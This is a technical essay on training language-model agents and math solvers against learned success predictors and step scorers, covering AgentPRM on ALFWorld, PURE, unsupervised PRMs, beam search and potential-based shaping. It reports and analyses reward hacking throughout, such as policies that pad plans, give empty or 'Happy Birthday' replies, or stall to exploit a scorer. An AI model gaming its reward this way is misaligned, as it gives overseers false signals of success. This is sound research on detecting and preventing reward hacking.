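The policy writes two candidate actions for a recorded situation, the predictor ranks them, and the update makes the higher-ranked one more likely. Choudhury penalizes distance from the previous round's policy, where many developers would use the original policy, because the predictor learned from the previous policy's games and is most reliable close to them. Staying close also matters because the predictor's target for a move is the success rate when the previous policy plays the rest of the game. Once the new policy plays those later moves differently, even a perfectly fitted predictor estimates the previous policy's success rate rather than the new policy's.

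The new policy then generates its own 10,000 rollouts, and the loop repeats. Training therefore uses real outcomes at the start of each round, and Choudhury uses them again to pick the best of the resulting policies on validation games. During the several hundred training steps in between, the policy gets no feedback on whether it is winning.

### Three rounds

The test used 134 games from outside the training distribution. Choudhury also ran each policy with best-of-16, applying it to each move instead of to whole games. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

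| Policy | Success alone | Success with best-of-16 | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 64.9% | 67.9% | 3.0 | 9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% | 10.4 | 40% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 | 21% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% | 2.9 | 24% |

The method works, at least up to a point. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model at the time, won 76.1% of the games with prompting alone.

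Choudhury gives two reasons why best-of-n helped the later policies less: they had fewer failures left to fix, and the selection was overoptimizing the predictor. The first reason clearly accounts for some of the decline, since best-of-16 still removed a fifth to a quarter of the remaining failures in rounds 2 and 3. That is well below the 40% it removed in round 1, so overoptimization may also have contributed. But the results are too small to separate the two explanations, since each of the three small gains amounts to four games out of 134, and the whole improvement from round 2 to round 3 is three games.

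Within each round, success climbed and then flattened. Choudhury attributes the flattening to overoptimization and the next climb to the refitted predictor. Two of his other experiments point to another cause as well, because they raised the first round's peak success rate without changing the predictor. In one, half of the situations the policy trained on came from the games of a stronger 8-billion-parameter agent, and success reached 82% instead of 73.9%. In the other, the prompt told the policy to form a strategy and explore when generating candidate actions, and success reached 84%. If the same predictor could support 84%, the policy that stopped at 73.9% was limited at least partly by a lack of good actions to choose between.

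### The run that peaked at 82%

The clearest failure occurred in a run with a predictor fitted on 10,000 rollouts. After about 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall from 82% and ended at 70%, even though the predicted score on validation data rose the whole time.

The fall in success rate comes from a single run, but it is probably not due to chance. Choudhury's two evaluation sets have 134 and 139 games, and with samples of that size the chance error in a difference between two success rates is about 5 points. If the run used the standard loop, it included a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, which did not prevent the fall. That is consistent with the 2022 experiments on the artificial judge, where a penalty of this kind did little more than stop training early.

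The evidence is that the two curves diverge. The size of the gap between them means little, because the predictor scores single moves and the success rate counts whole games. Choudhury doesn't say which policy the run started from (its 82% peak is well above what the first round reached in the table) or describe what the agent was doing in the games it had begun to lose. Noise in the targets, stale targets and a real exploit would all produce curves like these.

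He says the failure occurs when the policy drifts too far from the predictor's training data or when the predictor was trained on too few rollouts. He says he controlled for drift and tested the amount of data by comparing 10,000 rollouts with 70,000. For 70,000 rollouts, he plots success rates and uses them to compare fitting the predictor to absolute scores with fitting it to rankings of pairs of actions. The two methods did about equally well. He doesn't show the predicted scores for 70,000 rollouts, so it is unknown whether seven times as many real outcomes removed the failure, postponed it or made no difference.

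It is also unclear how many rollouts produced the main results. The set-up description gives 10,000 per round, but a later table attributes the same 73.9% and 85.8% to 70,000. Another of Choudhury's runs with 10,000 rollouts started at 64%, dropped to 32% and then recovered, which he attributes to noise in the predictor. That drop is hard to reconcile with a smooth rise from the same starting level, so I lean towards the larger figure being right for the table.

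If so, the table shows the results of refitting with plenty of real outcomes, and the two unstable runs show the results with one-seventh as many.

### Why several predictors gave no warning

Choudhury tried to detect the failure with an ensemble of predictors, each trained on a different portion of the data. All of their scores rose as the policy trained.

An ensemble exposes errors that differ between its members, but these predictors were likely to share errors. Suppose the old policy went to the microwave almost only when it was already holding the right mug. Trips to the microwave then precede wins in every portion of the data, and every predictor may learn to rate such a trip highly, whatever the agent is carrying. A new policy that goes there empty-handed raises all the scores at once. Splitting the data can't help, because every portion lacks games in which the agent arrives without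 the mug and loses.

Choudhury reports that all the scores rose, but not how far apart they were. For example, if three predictors each started at 0.70 and moved to 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, all their scores would have risen, but their growing disagreement might still have been a useful warning. His result is evidence against relying on a drop in some predictor's score to detect overoptimization, but it doesn't test whether disagreement between predictors would work.

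He ends by asking how to detect overoptimization reliably without measuring the success rate, a measurement he calls difficult to scale. It isn't very difficult in ALFWorld, where 134 games at about 13 moves each take some 1,700 moves. But if a developer's results took three months to arrive, training would be long past step 400 when the first ones came in.

### Borrowing outcomes from another policy

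One of his remedies uses outcomes that somebody already has. The setting allows only 10,000 new rollouts, but an older reference policy with a 65% success rate is available. Choudhury blends the usual target with the reference policy's *advantage* for the move, meaning how much the move improves that policy's prospects:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

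V is the reference policy's expected result from a situation, s′ is the situation after the move, and r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends. With α at one half, success rose steadily through step 700 and reached 82%, whereas success in the run without the blend had fallen to 32% along the way.

The steadiness came from training V on more data: 70,000 rollouts of the reference policy, seven times as many as the new policy was allowed. A business with years of records from an earlier system could use them the same way, since those outcomes are already known. V would then reflect the earlier system's judgment, though here the new policy ended 17 points above the reference policy. Choudhury plots only the success rate for this run, so whether the predicted score stayed accurate is unknown.

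A second variant, InversePRM, trains its predictor without outcomes, using 10,000 games played by an expert agent that wins 91.0% of the time. It treats the value of a move minus the discounted value of the next move as the reward for that step, and the predictor learns to make this reward large on the expert's steps and small on the learner's. Success reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% for a policy that imitated the expert's games. This looks attractive where outcomes are slow but good examples exist. However, someone still has to know which examples are good, and Choudhury did not run the long test that exposed the fall from 82% to 70% on this variant.

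### One small model and one short game

These results come from a 3-billion-parameter model in one text game, where outcomes arrive within minutes. The game is also easy to replay from the same start, which the averaging step requires. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that methods that estimate success by running many episodes from each state can't work on robots, because nobody can reset the physical world at will. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) adds that step scores from repeated rollouts have been limited to fairly simple tasks with few turns and become infeasible on long, complex ones. Both papers propose alternatives, but businesses face the same obstacle to using repeated rollouts.

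Training on ALFWorld doesn't strictly require a predictor either. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on final results alone with a standard method and reached 77.6%. Their own method adds a predictor of eventual success and reached 97.4%. It keeps the real result in the training signal throughout and reduces the predictor's weight when its forecasts match real results poorly. The result is therefore little evidence of what happens when a larger model is trained on its predictor alone.

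Nobody appears to have published a replication of the fall from 82% to 70%. There also seems to be no test on a larger model or a longer task that trains a policy only against a predictor fitted to eventual success and then plots both scores. (A separate method by Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, shares the name and is easy to mistake for one.)

Xi and colleagues used several kinds of predictor to guide a search over possible moves, and widened the search from 2 retained candidates with 2 continuations each to 8 with 8. On a web-shopping task with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, results with a predictor trained on the outcomes of whole attempts fell from 19.5 to 8.0 as the search widened, while results with their own step-by-step predictor rose from 30.5 to 62.5. The first predictor was being used to score incomplete attempts, so the drop may be due as much to this misuse as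 to optimization pressure.

The 2026 work on bigger models and longer tasks changes some other part of the set-up:

- *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) covers models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the reward the agent was trained on and a hidden measure of the real goal, and the pattern held across those sizes. The reward was misspecified by design, not learned.
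- Bansal and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the wholesaler's actual end-of-quarter profit, with no learned predictor. On an unseen business it gained $1,489 a quarter over the untrained model, with a standard error of $1,133.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) describes the closest related case, a 9-billion-parameter video-editing agent trained to cut film trailers. The hardest type of task took more than 60 turns. The reward consisted of a score for the finished edit and a score for each turn from a language model judge. The judge was never fitted to outcomes, so it isn't a predictor like AgentPRM.

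The reward included the outcome throughout training, but the curves still resemble those in other cases of overoptimization. With the weight on the turn scores fixed, those scores kept rising while the score for finished work declined after update 30 of 50. The agent inspected more frames, reasoned at greater length and made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 for an agent trained on finished work alone. It ran out of budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the other agent.

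Zhao and colleagues then lowered the weight on the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent ran out of budget in only 6.2% of attempts, and its average score on held-out tasks was 0.447, compared with 0.334 for the fixed weight and 0.413 for training on finished work alone. Most of the advantage over training on finished work alone came from the longest tasks. The schedule requires the score for finished work during the last 20 updates, which a developer with late outcomes does not have.

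## Mathematics solvers trained on step-by-step scores

Choudhury's curves for the household agent show success falling while the predicted score rose, but they don't show what the agent had started doing. When mathematics problems have known answers, a program can quickly check a solver's final answers, so researchers can track predicted and actual success throughout training and then read the solutions that the predictor overrated to see what the solver is doing. The delay is artificial, since the experimenters have the real outcome and keep some or all of it out of the training signal.

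### Success predictors and error finders

A step scorer is a process reward model for written solutions. It reads the problem and the solution so far, often divided into steps at blank lines, and scores the latest step. Developers use the name for two kinds of model that estimate different things.

Some step scorers estimate the chance of eventual success. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They had the policy repeatedly complete sample solutions from each step and used the share of completions that succeeded as the training target, as Choudhury later did. This requires a known answer to every training problem but no human judgment of the steps.

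Others look for mistakes. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained theirs on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use only the position of the first error, because it is unclear what makes a step correct once an earlier one is wrong. If the scorer gives step t a probability $r_t$ of being correct, the probability that the first error is at step j is

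$$p(j) = (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t$$

and training raises this probability for the position that people marked. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for a three-step solution, the probability is 0.50 that the first error is in step 3 and 0.22 that there is no error at all.

An estimate of whether a step is correct can disagree with an estimate of whether the solver will reach the right answer. A solver that usually catches and corrects its mistakes still has a good chance of succeeding after a wrong step, while a stuck solver has a poor chance even if its last step was correct. The estimates differ most on unfinished solutions, which may be free of errors only because the solver hasn't attempted anything difficult yet. A high score from an error finder therefore doesn't predict a correct final answer.

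### What a scorer notices when the text changes

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, examined two public scorers. The Skywork scorer estimates the chance of success, and the Qwen scorer looks for the first error. The researchers had GPT-4o edit existing solutions or their questions and measured the average change in the scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Skywork scorer | Qwen scorer |
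|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution, same mathematics | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Delete the question | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Rewording didn't change either scorer's scores, nor should it have. But the Skywork score fell by only 0.15 for an invented assumption, and the Qwen score hardly changed when the question was removed. The results for swapped questions are confusing because Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork score typically dropped by about 0.8 and the Qwen score barely moved, which doesn't fit their own averages.

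The table suggests that each scorer catches some kinds of fault and misses others, and a policy in training can move towards the faults the scorer misses. Their broader conclusion, that such scorers detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning, goes too far for the Qwen scorer, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers stopped matching.

### High scores for wrong and empty solutions

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on each scorer alone, using problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition. They summarize the results as predicted scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but in the Skywork run the predicted score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen scorer, the predicted score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

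Training against the Skywork scorer led the policy to write long, elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. To measure how much of the score gain came from style, the researchers had the trained policy's solutions to unseen 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 after rewording. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Ordinary solutions lost only 0.02 when reworded, so rewording alone probably doesn't explain the drop, though that test used a larger Skywork model. The remaining 57% of the gain doesn't show better mathematics, because the policy gets almost every answer wrong and may have learned to write content that the scorer overrates.

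With the Qwen scorer, the policy ended up writing the same sentence for every problem, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a scorer that looks for errors would not penalize it.

These runs are only weak evidence that training damages a capable solver, because a policy that solves almost none of its problems has little accuracy to lose. Cheng and colleagues started from stronger policies on easier problems, and their step scores helped for a while.

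### Sum, last or lowest

Training needs to turn the step scores into credit for a whole solution. Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for the Skywork scorer and the lowest score for the Qwen scorer, following how each was trained. Conventional reinforcement learning adds up the scores. Suppose four answers to one problem receive these invented step scores:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Last | Lowest |
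|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Eight steps of planning, no calculation | 0.6 each | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong solution with a convincing ending | 0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 | 2.45 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| One harmless opening sentence | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The correct solution never wins. Adding favors the planner because every further step brings more reward, taking the last score favors the convincing ending, and taking the lowest favors the answer that risks least. (Crediting each step with the change in predicted success removes the reward for padding, since the changes add up to the last prediction minus the first.)

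Cheng and colleagues saw the planning failure in training. In one example, a solution had three planning steps with scores of 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, followed by six solving steps that included four errors. Their scorer, which can give negative scores, gave the first wrong step −0.53. When each step is credited with the sum of its own score and all later scores, the three planning steps get 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solving steps get negative credit. The update therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely. One resulting policy answered a trigonometry problem with seven headed steps that explained which identities to use but calculated nothing.

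Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that multiplies each step's score by a weight that grows as the score falls. In the nine-step example, this makes all nine steps less likely and affects the first wrong step the most.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the step scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five test sets was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Training on the lowest step score was stable for over 200 training steps and reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the steps needed when training on checked answers.

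A second failure came from the baseline, which training subtracts from an answer's score so that the answer earns credit only for beating other answers to the same problem. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other answers' average score per step at every step. Suppose two answers each have a combined score of 0.6, one with two steps and the other with six. The short answer averages 0.3 per step and the long one 0.1, so the short answer gets 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 and the long one gets 0.6 − 6 × 0.3 = −1.2. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines that separate steps and write the whole solution as one step, which left no intermediate steps to score. Spreading the baseline over tokens (the small units of text that a language model writes) avoided this.

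The third failure appeared in every run trained on step scores alone, even with the lowest score and the better baseline. Around step 270 in one run, accuracy fell sharply while the combined step score rose, and the policy produced empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer's input, which includes only the text up to the current step and so doesn't show that nothing follows.

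A success predictor could have the same weakness. In its training data, a complete solution always followed the opening sentence, so a high score for that sentence is accurate on an easy problem. The score becomes wrong once the policy learns to stop after the opening sentence.

### What checked answers changed

Cheng and colleagues then trained the policy with step scores on all 8,000 training problems and checked final answers on a random 800 of them. A correct answer earned 1 extra point. The setup that had failed at training step 270 with step scores alone now trained stably, and average test accuracy was 53.3%, the highest of any version.

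The gain from combining step scores with checked answers is less solid than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one competition, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four test sets rose by about half a point. The combination also did better with the two other policies trained in the paper, by two and three points. The paper's table gives an average of 49.3% for step scores alone, but the five results in that row average 48.3%, the same as for training on checked answers alone.

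They also report the best version saved during each run. Choosing that version requires knowing the real accuracy, and a developer without checked answers might have kept the policy that answers "Happy Birthday." Even the "step scores only" results therefore used checked answers to decide when to stop.

Checking answers can also reward bad solutions. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the step scores in a run that also used checked answers, training collapsed at step 365. Some long, highly repetitive solutions had earned the extra point for a correct answer, and within five updates the policy was repeating itself everywhere. Withholding the point from repetitive solutions didn't help much, because the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms.

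### Two scorers that look alike until training

Gadetsky and colleagues repeated the PURE experiment with two new scorers built from the same 14-billion-parameter language model and the same solutions. The *supervised* scorer learned from the human labels in PRM800K, and the *unsupervised* one was trained without labels. For each guess at the first error, the researchers wrote a plus after every earlier step and a minus after the suspected error, then measured the probability the original language model assigned to those marks. They did this for about 13 solutions at once, so that earlier ones served as examples. They trained the unsupervised scorer to guess positions that made the marks probable. This procedure also had a loophole, since marking every solution the same way could make the marks very probable. The researchers added a penalty to discourage this.

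As a judge of finished answers, neither scorer had an advantage. When each picked the best of 8 solutions, average accuracy was 60.0% with the supervised scorer and 60.1% with the unsupervised one. Eight public scorers fell between 60.0% and 60.8%. In reinforcement learning, with three runs for each combination, the two behaved very differently:

| Policy | Supervised scorer | Unsupervised scorer |
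|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 iterations | No collapse in 532 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred | No collapse in 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty replies from about iteration 30 | One-step replies from about iteration 100 |

The one-step replies were correct but unfinished. When asked for the constant in a parabola's equation, the policy wrote only that it would start from the two given points. The scorer scored replies like this between 0.94 and 0.99.

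To separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method, the researchers trained a third scorer with the supervised method on labels from the unsupervised scorer. Qwen2.5-7B still exploited it, this time by writing complete solutions as one long step, but it no longer gave empty replies. This suggests that the human labels caused the empty replies, which were the worst failure, though nobody has identified what in those labels makes empty replies score well.

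Choosing among a few finished answers didn't reveal these problems, because an untrained policy almost never gives an empty reply. Reinforcement learning makes empty replies more common as soon as they score above average. Choosing among finished answers also showed little difference between ways of combining step scores. When Gadetsky and colleagues picked the best of 8 answers by either the last step's score or the product of all step scores, average accuracy differed by at most one point.

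Their runs also contradict Cheng and colleagues on checked answers. These runs used the same code, the same 10% of problems and the same learning rate, but the supervised scorer still failed on all three policies when checked answers were added. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it failed earlier than it had without them.

A rough calculation suggests how both results could be right. After the collapse, the supervised scorer gave empty replies about 0.65. Suppose it gives an honest solution 0.3, and honest solutions are correct 60% of the time. If one answer in ten is checked, sending empty replies gains 0.35 on every problem and loses an average of 0.6 on each checked problem, or 0.06 per problem overall. About 58% of answers would have to be checked before honest solutions earned more reward. If the scorer gave empty replies only 0.05 more than honest solutions, checking 10% would be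 enough. The share of real outcomes that a training run needs therefore depends on the size of the predictor's worst error, which developers usually don't know in advance.

Those outcomes also have to be recent. Results that came back three months later would describe a policy that was still writing solutions.

### Search at answer time

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use the step scorer while the policy solves a problem. *Beam search* keeps a set of partial solutions, extends each by one step in several ways, scores the extensions and keeps only the best. Like best-of-n, it selects for whatever the scorer overrates.

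Snell and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 500 competition problems with PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model. They first tried a scorer trained on human labels, but even best-of-n sampling exploited it easily, probably because the labels were for GPT-4's solutions rather than PaLM's. They switched to a success predictor trained on PaLM's own continuations and used its score at the last step as the score for the whole solution.

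With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. As the budget grew to 256 solutions, its advantage shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-n. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. A more thorough variant, which simulated a few steps ahead before scoring, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

Beam search applies much more optimization pressure than its budget suggests. Best-of-256 selects once, which moves the output 4.5 nats from the policy. A beam search that keeps the top quarter of its partial solutions adds about log 4, or 1.4 nats, at every step. Over a ten-step solution, this adds up to roughly 14 nats before the final selection.

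On easier problems, larger budgets made beam search worse but did not hurt best-of-n. On moderately hard problems, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest ones nothing helped much. Snell and colleagues suggest that the policy already solves many easy problems, so extra search mainly amplifies the scorer's quirks, while on harder problems search steers the policy toward solutions it would rarely write unaided.

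Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a formula for when to stop widening the search. They assume one good candidate whose true quality is Δ above that of n − 1 equally bad ones, and normally distributed scoring errors with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the bad candidates gets a bonus of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest useful number of candidates,

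$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The limit is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ and about 91 when Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

However, the formula doesn't imply that searching beyond this limit does harm. Past the limit, the highest-scoring bad candidate tends to outscore the good one. But if all errors have the same distribution, the good candidate is still more likely to be selected than any single bad one, so selection beats a random pick at every n. Search does harm only if the errors favor bad solutions.

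Dalal and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 reasoning questions, keeping up to 4 partial solutions (the search width) and considering up to 16 candidates per step. With a trained step scorer, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points. When the score was the model's own confidence in its text, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. The larger loss is uncertain because the standard error was 3.4 points. They did not find the width at which the trained scorer stops helping, because testing one subject at width 4 took about a week on one GPU. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) similarly argues that developers should match the search method to the reward model as well as to the policy and the problem.

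Another option is to use the predictor only at the end. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyze a search that discards partial solutions by the policy's own probabilities and applies the reward model only to finished answers. This puts less optimization pressure on the reward model, because the search selects by its scores only once. Their guarantee requires the best solution to be more probable per step, at every length, than any alternative. They construct a case that violates this condition, in which a search that keeps one partial solution loses the best answer at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. The losses that Dalal and colleagues measured with the model's own confidence suggest that real policies often don't meet the condition.

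## Crediting actions by the change in predicted success

The mathematics solvers learned to pad their answers because their step scores were added up. This problem doesn't depend on scoring errors, so a more accurate scorer wouldn't necessarily fix it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a three-state example in which training on perfectly accurate predictions produces the worst possible policy.

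### A stepping stone that pays too well

An agent moves between a common state, a stepping stone and a payoff. Each step in the common state earns 0, each step on the stepping stone earns −1, and each visit to the payoff earns M, a large number. The agent has two actions, *move* and *stay*. In the common state, moving reaches the stepping stone with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. From the stepping stone, moving always reaches the payoff, and from the payoff the agent always returns to the common state. Staying keeps the agent in the common state or on the stepping stone, and it can remain in either forever.

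The goal is the highest average reward per step. An agent that always moves waits 1/ε steps on average in the common state, then spends one step on the stepping stone and one at the payoff. Its average is therefore

$$\frac{M-1}{1/\varepsilon+2}.$$

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 99/102, or about 0.97. An agent that stays on the stepping stone forever averages −1, the lowest average any policy can get.

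Now suppose the training signal is right everywhere except on the stepping stone, where it pays M/20 instead of charging 1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Training signal per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1 | 5 |

The agent can collect the payoff only about once every 102 steps, so a much smaller reward that it can collect on every step adds up to more. A per-step reward of M/20 is enough to cause the failure whenever ε is below 1/19. With the numbers in the table, a per-step reward of 1, a hundredth of the payoff, would be enough.

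The theorem in the paper concerns a particular kind of error. Let V(s) be the value of a state, meaning how much more reward the best policy expects from starting there than from starting in the common state. The training signal *conflates* reward and value if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

for some β above zero. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, however small, the policy that maximizes the signal earns −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. In the example above, β of about 2% is sufficient.

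At β = 1 the signal is the value itself, with no error. The stepping stone has a value of 97.1 and the payoff 99.0, which is correct because an agent on the stepping stone is one step from the payoff. But if training uses those values as rewards, staying on the stepping stone earns 97.1 per step, while always moving earns 1.9. Staying is the best policy whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), about 1.01 here, so almost any payoff worth reaching causes the agent to stall.

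In Karwowski and colleagues' geometric picture, a reward is an arrow and the achievable policies form a shape with flat faces. No policy can reach the payoff often, so here the shape is a very flat triangle. The true reward points almost straight up from the triangle's long side, so a slight tilt is enough to make a different corner the best policy.

Developers can create such a signal unintentionally. Many reward models learn from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, and the usual fitting method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. But people also consider where the clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues show that if each choice compares two single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward is V plus a constant. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a case from a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues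 on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player must climb a ladder to reach a key, and the agent trained on human choices stopped at the top of the ladder.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper says its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. It predicts trouble wherever the agent can reach the big rewards only rarely and can linger in promising but unrewarding situations. A sales agent whose daily reward is the predicted chance of closing a deal fits that description, since it gets 0.9 every day a deal stays 90% likely to close and nothing more once the deal closes.

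The damage comes from adding up predictions over time. Choudhury's household agent was trained to pick the action with the higher predicted success in a given situation, which avoids this problem. On the stepping stone, moving leads to a state worth 99.0 and staying leads to one worth 97.1, so an agent trained this way would move.

### Paying for the change

The remedy is to reward the change in value from one state to the next. In the example, reaching the stepping stone then gives a reward of 97.1, going on to the payoff gives 2.0, and falling back to the common state gives −99.0. These rewards sum to zero, apart from rounding, and staying put gives zero. If training adds them to the true reward, always moving still averages 0.97 and staying on the stepping stone still averages −1.

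Reinforcement learning researchers call this *potential-based shaping*, after a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell. It works for any function Φ of the state, because each state's Φ enters the total once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when the agent leaves:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Over a long run the right-hand side stays bounded, so its average per step goes to zero. When rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the credit for each step becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the discounted total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The first term goes to zero as T grows, and the second is the same for every policy. A bad Φ can therefore slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best. The true reward has to remain in the signal, because without it every policy in the three-state example would average zero.

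In a task that ends in success or failure, the natural choice for Φ is the predicted chance of success, p. If the real outcome S (1 or 0) replaces the last prediction, the changes from step t onward add up to

$$S-p_t.$$

Suppose the predictions are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, and the attempt then fails. The changes are +0.2, −0.3, +0.5 and −0.9, and the first action's credit is their sum, −0.5. If the fourth prediction had been 0.1 instead of 0.9, the last two changes would have been −0.3 and −0.1, but the first action's credit would still be −0.5 because errors in the later predictions cancel in the sum.

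The credit still includes p_t, but the predictor makes this prediction before the policy acts, so it is the same for every action. Say the policy chooses equally often between an action that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time. A correct p_t of 0.5 gives them average credits of +0.1 and −0.1, while a badly wrong p_t of 0.9 gives −0.3 and −0.5. In both cases the better action is 0.1 above the policy's average and the worse one 0.1 below, and that margin determines the average policy-gradient update. The wrong prediction does make learning noisier. Here it raises the variance of the update from a single attempt by two-thirds, so the policy needs about 1.7 times as many attempts to learn equally precisely.

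Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that a critic resists reward hacking better than a process reward model does. Their reason is that subtracting a value estimate leaves the training objective unchanged on average. This holds when credit is calculated through to the real outcome, but developers often stop the calculation earlier.

### How the error returns

They have a good reason to. S − p_t holds an action responsible for everything that happened afterwards, including luck and later mistakes. In a 50-step task, a good first move often gets negative credit because of a blunder at step 40. The usual fix multiplies each later change by another factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1:

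$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{H-1}\lambda^l\,(p_{t+l+1}-p_{t+l})$$

where H is the number of steps left. With λ = 1 this is S − p_t again. With λ = 0, only the immediate change counts.

When λ is below 1, the intermediate predictions stop cancelling. The prediction j steps ahead enters with weight λ^{j−1} when the agent arrives and leaves with weight λ^j, so (1 − λ)λ^{j−1} of it remains. Liu and colleagues write the result as

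$$\hat A_t+p_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=1}^{H-1}\lambda^{j-1}p_{t+j}+\lambda^{H-1}S.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of predictions and the real outcome, and the outcome's share shrinks quickly with distance:

| Steps left | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 63% | 39% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

Even with λ = 0.95, an action 50 steps from the end gets 92% of its credit from the predictor.

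Liu and colleagues prove that if the predictor is exact, the average credit is right for every λ and discounting can only reduce the noise. If each prediction may be off by up to e, the average credit may be off by up to (1 − λ^{H−1})e, so the credit is sure to rank two actions correctly only if their true chances of success differ by more than twice that amount. With e = 0.1, λ = 0.95 and 50 steps left, they would have to differ by more than 18 percentage points, a difference that single actions rarely make.

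A policy can also exploit the discount. Suppose some action, such as declaring a job finished, raises the prediction by 0.5 without improving anything, and the prediction falls back 20 steps later. With λ = 1, the rise and the fall cancel. With λ = 0.95, the fall counts for only 36% as much as the rise, so the action still gets a net credit of 0.32.

Delayed outcomes cause a worse problem. If S is still unknown when training runs, the last prediction, p_T, has to stand in for it. Even with λ = 1, the total credit for the action at step t is then p_T − p_t, so every action's credit includes the full error of the final prediction. Rewarding changes in the prediction still removes the incentive to stall or pad, but the policy gains just as much from an ending that the predictor overrates. Waiting for S would give correct credit, but only to a policy that is outdated by the time S is known.

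### Critics lose sight of distant outcomes

How much this matters depends on how good the predictions are far from the end of a task, and several studies from 2026 find that they are poor. Liu and colleagues tested the critic used in PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. From the same point in a task, they sampled several possible actions, played each one out several times, and measured how often the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the playouts did. On the household tasks of ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store, agreement fell as the number of remaining steps grew, and it was close to chance for the third of situations farthest from the end. Agreement also fluctuated during training. Part of the decline may come from the measurement, since early actions probably differ less in their effects, and a few playouts per action can't reliably rank actions that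 are nearly equal.

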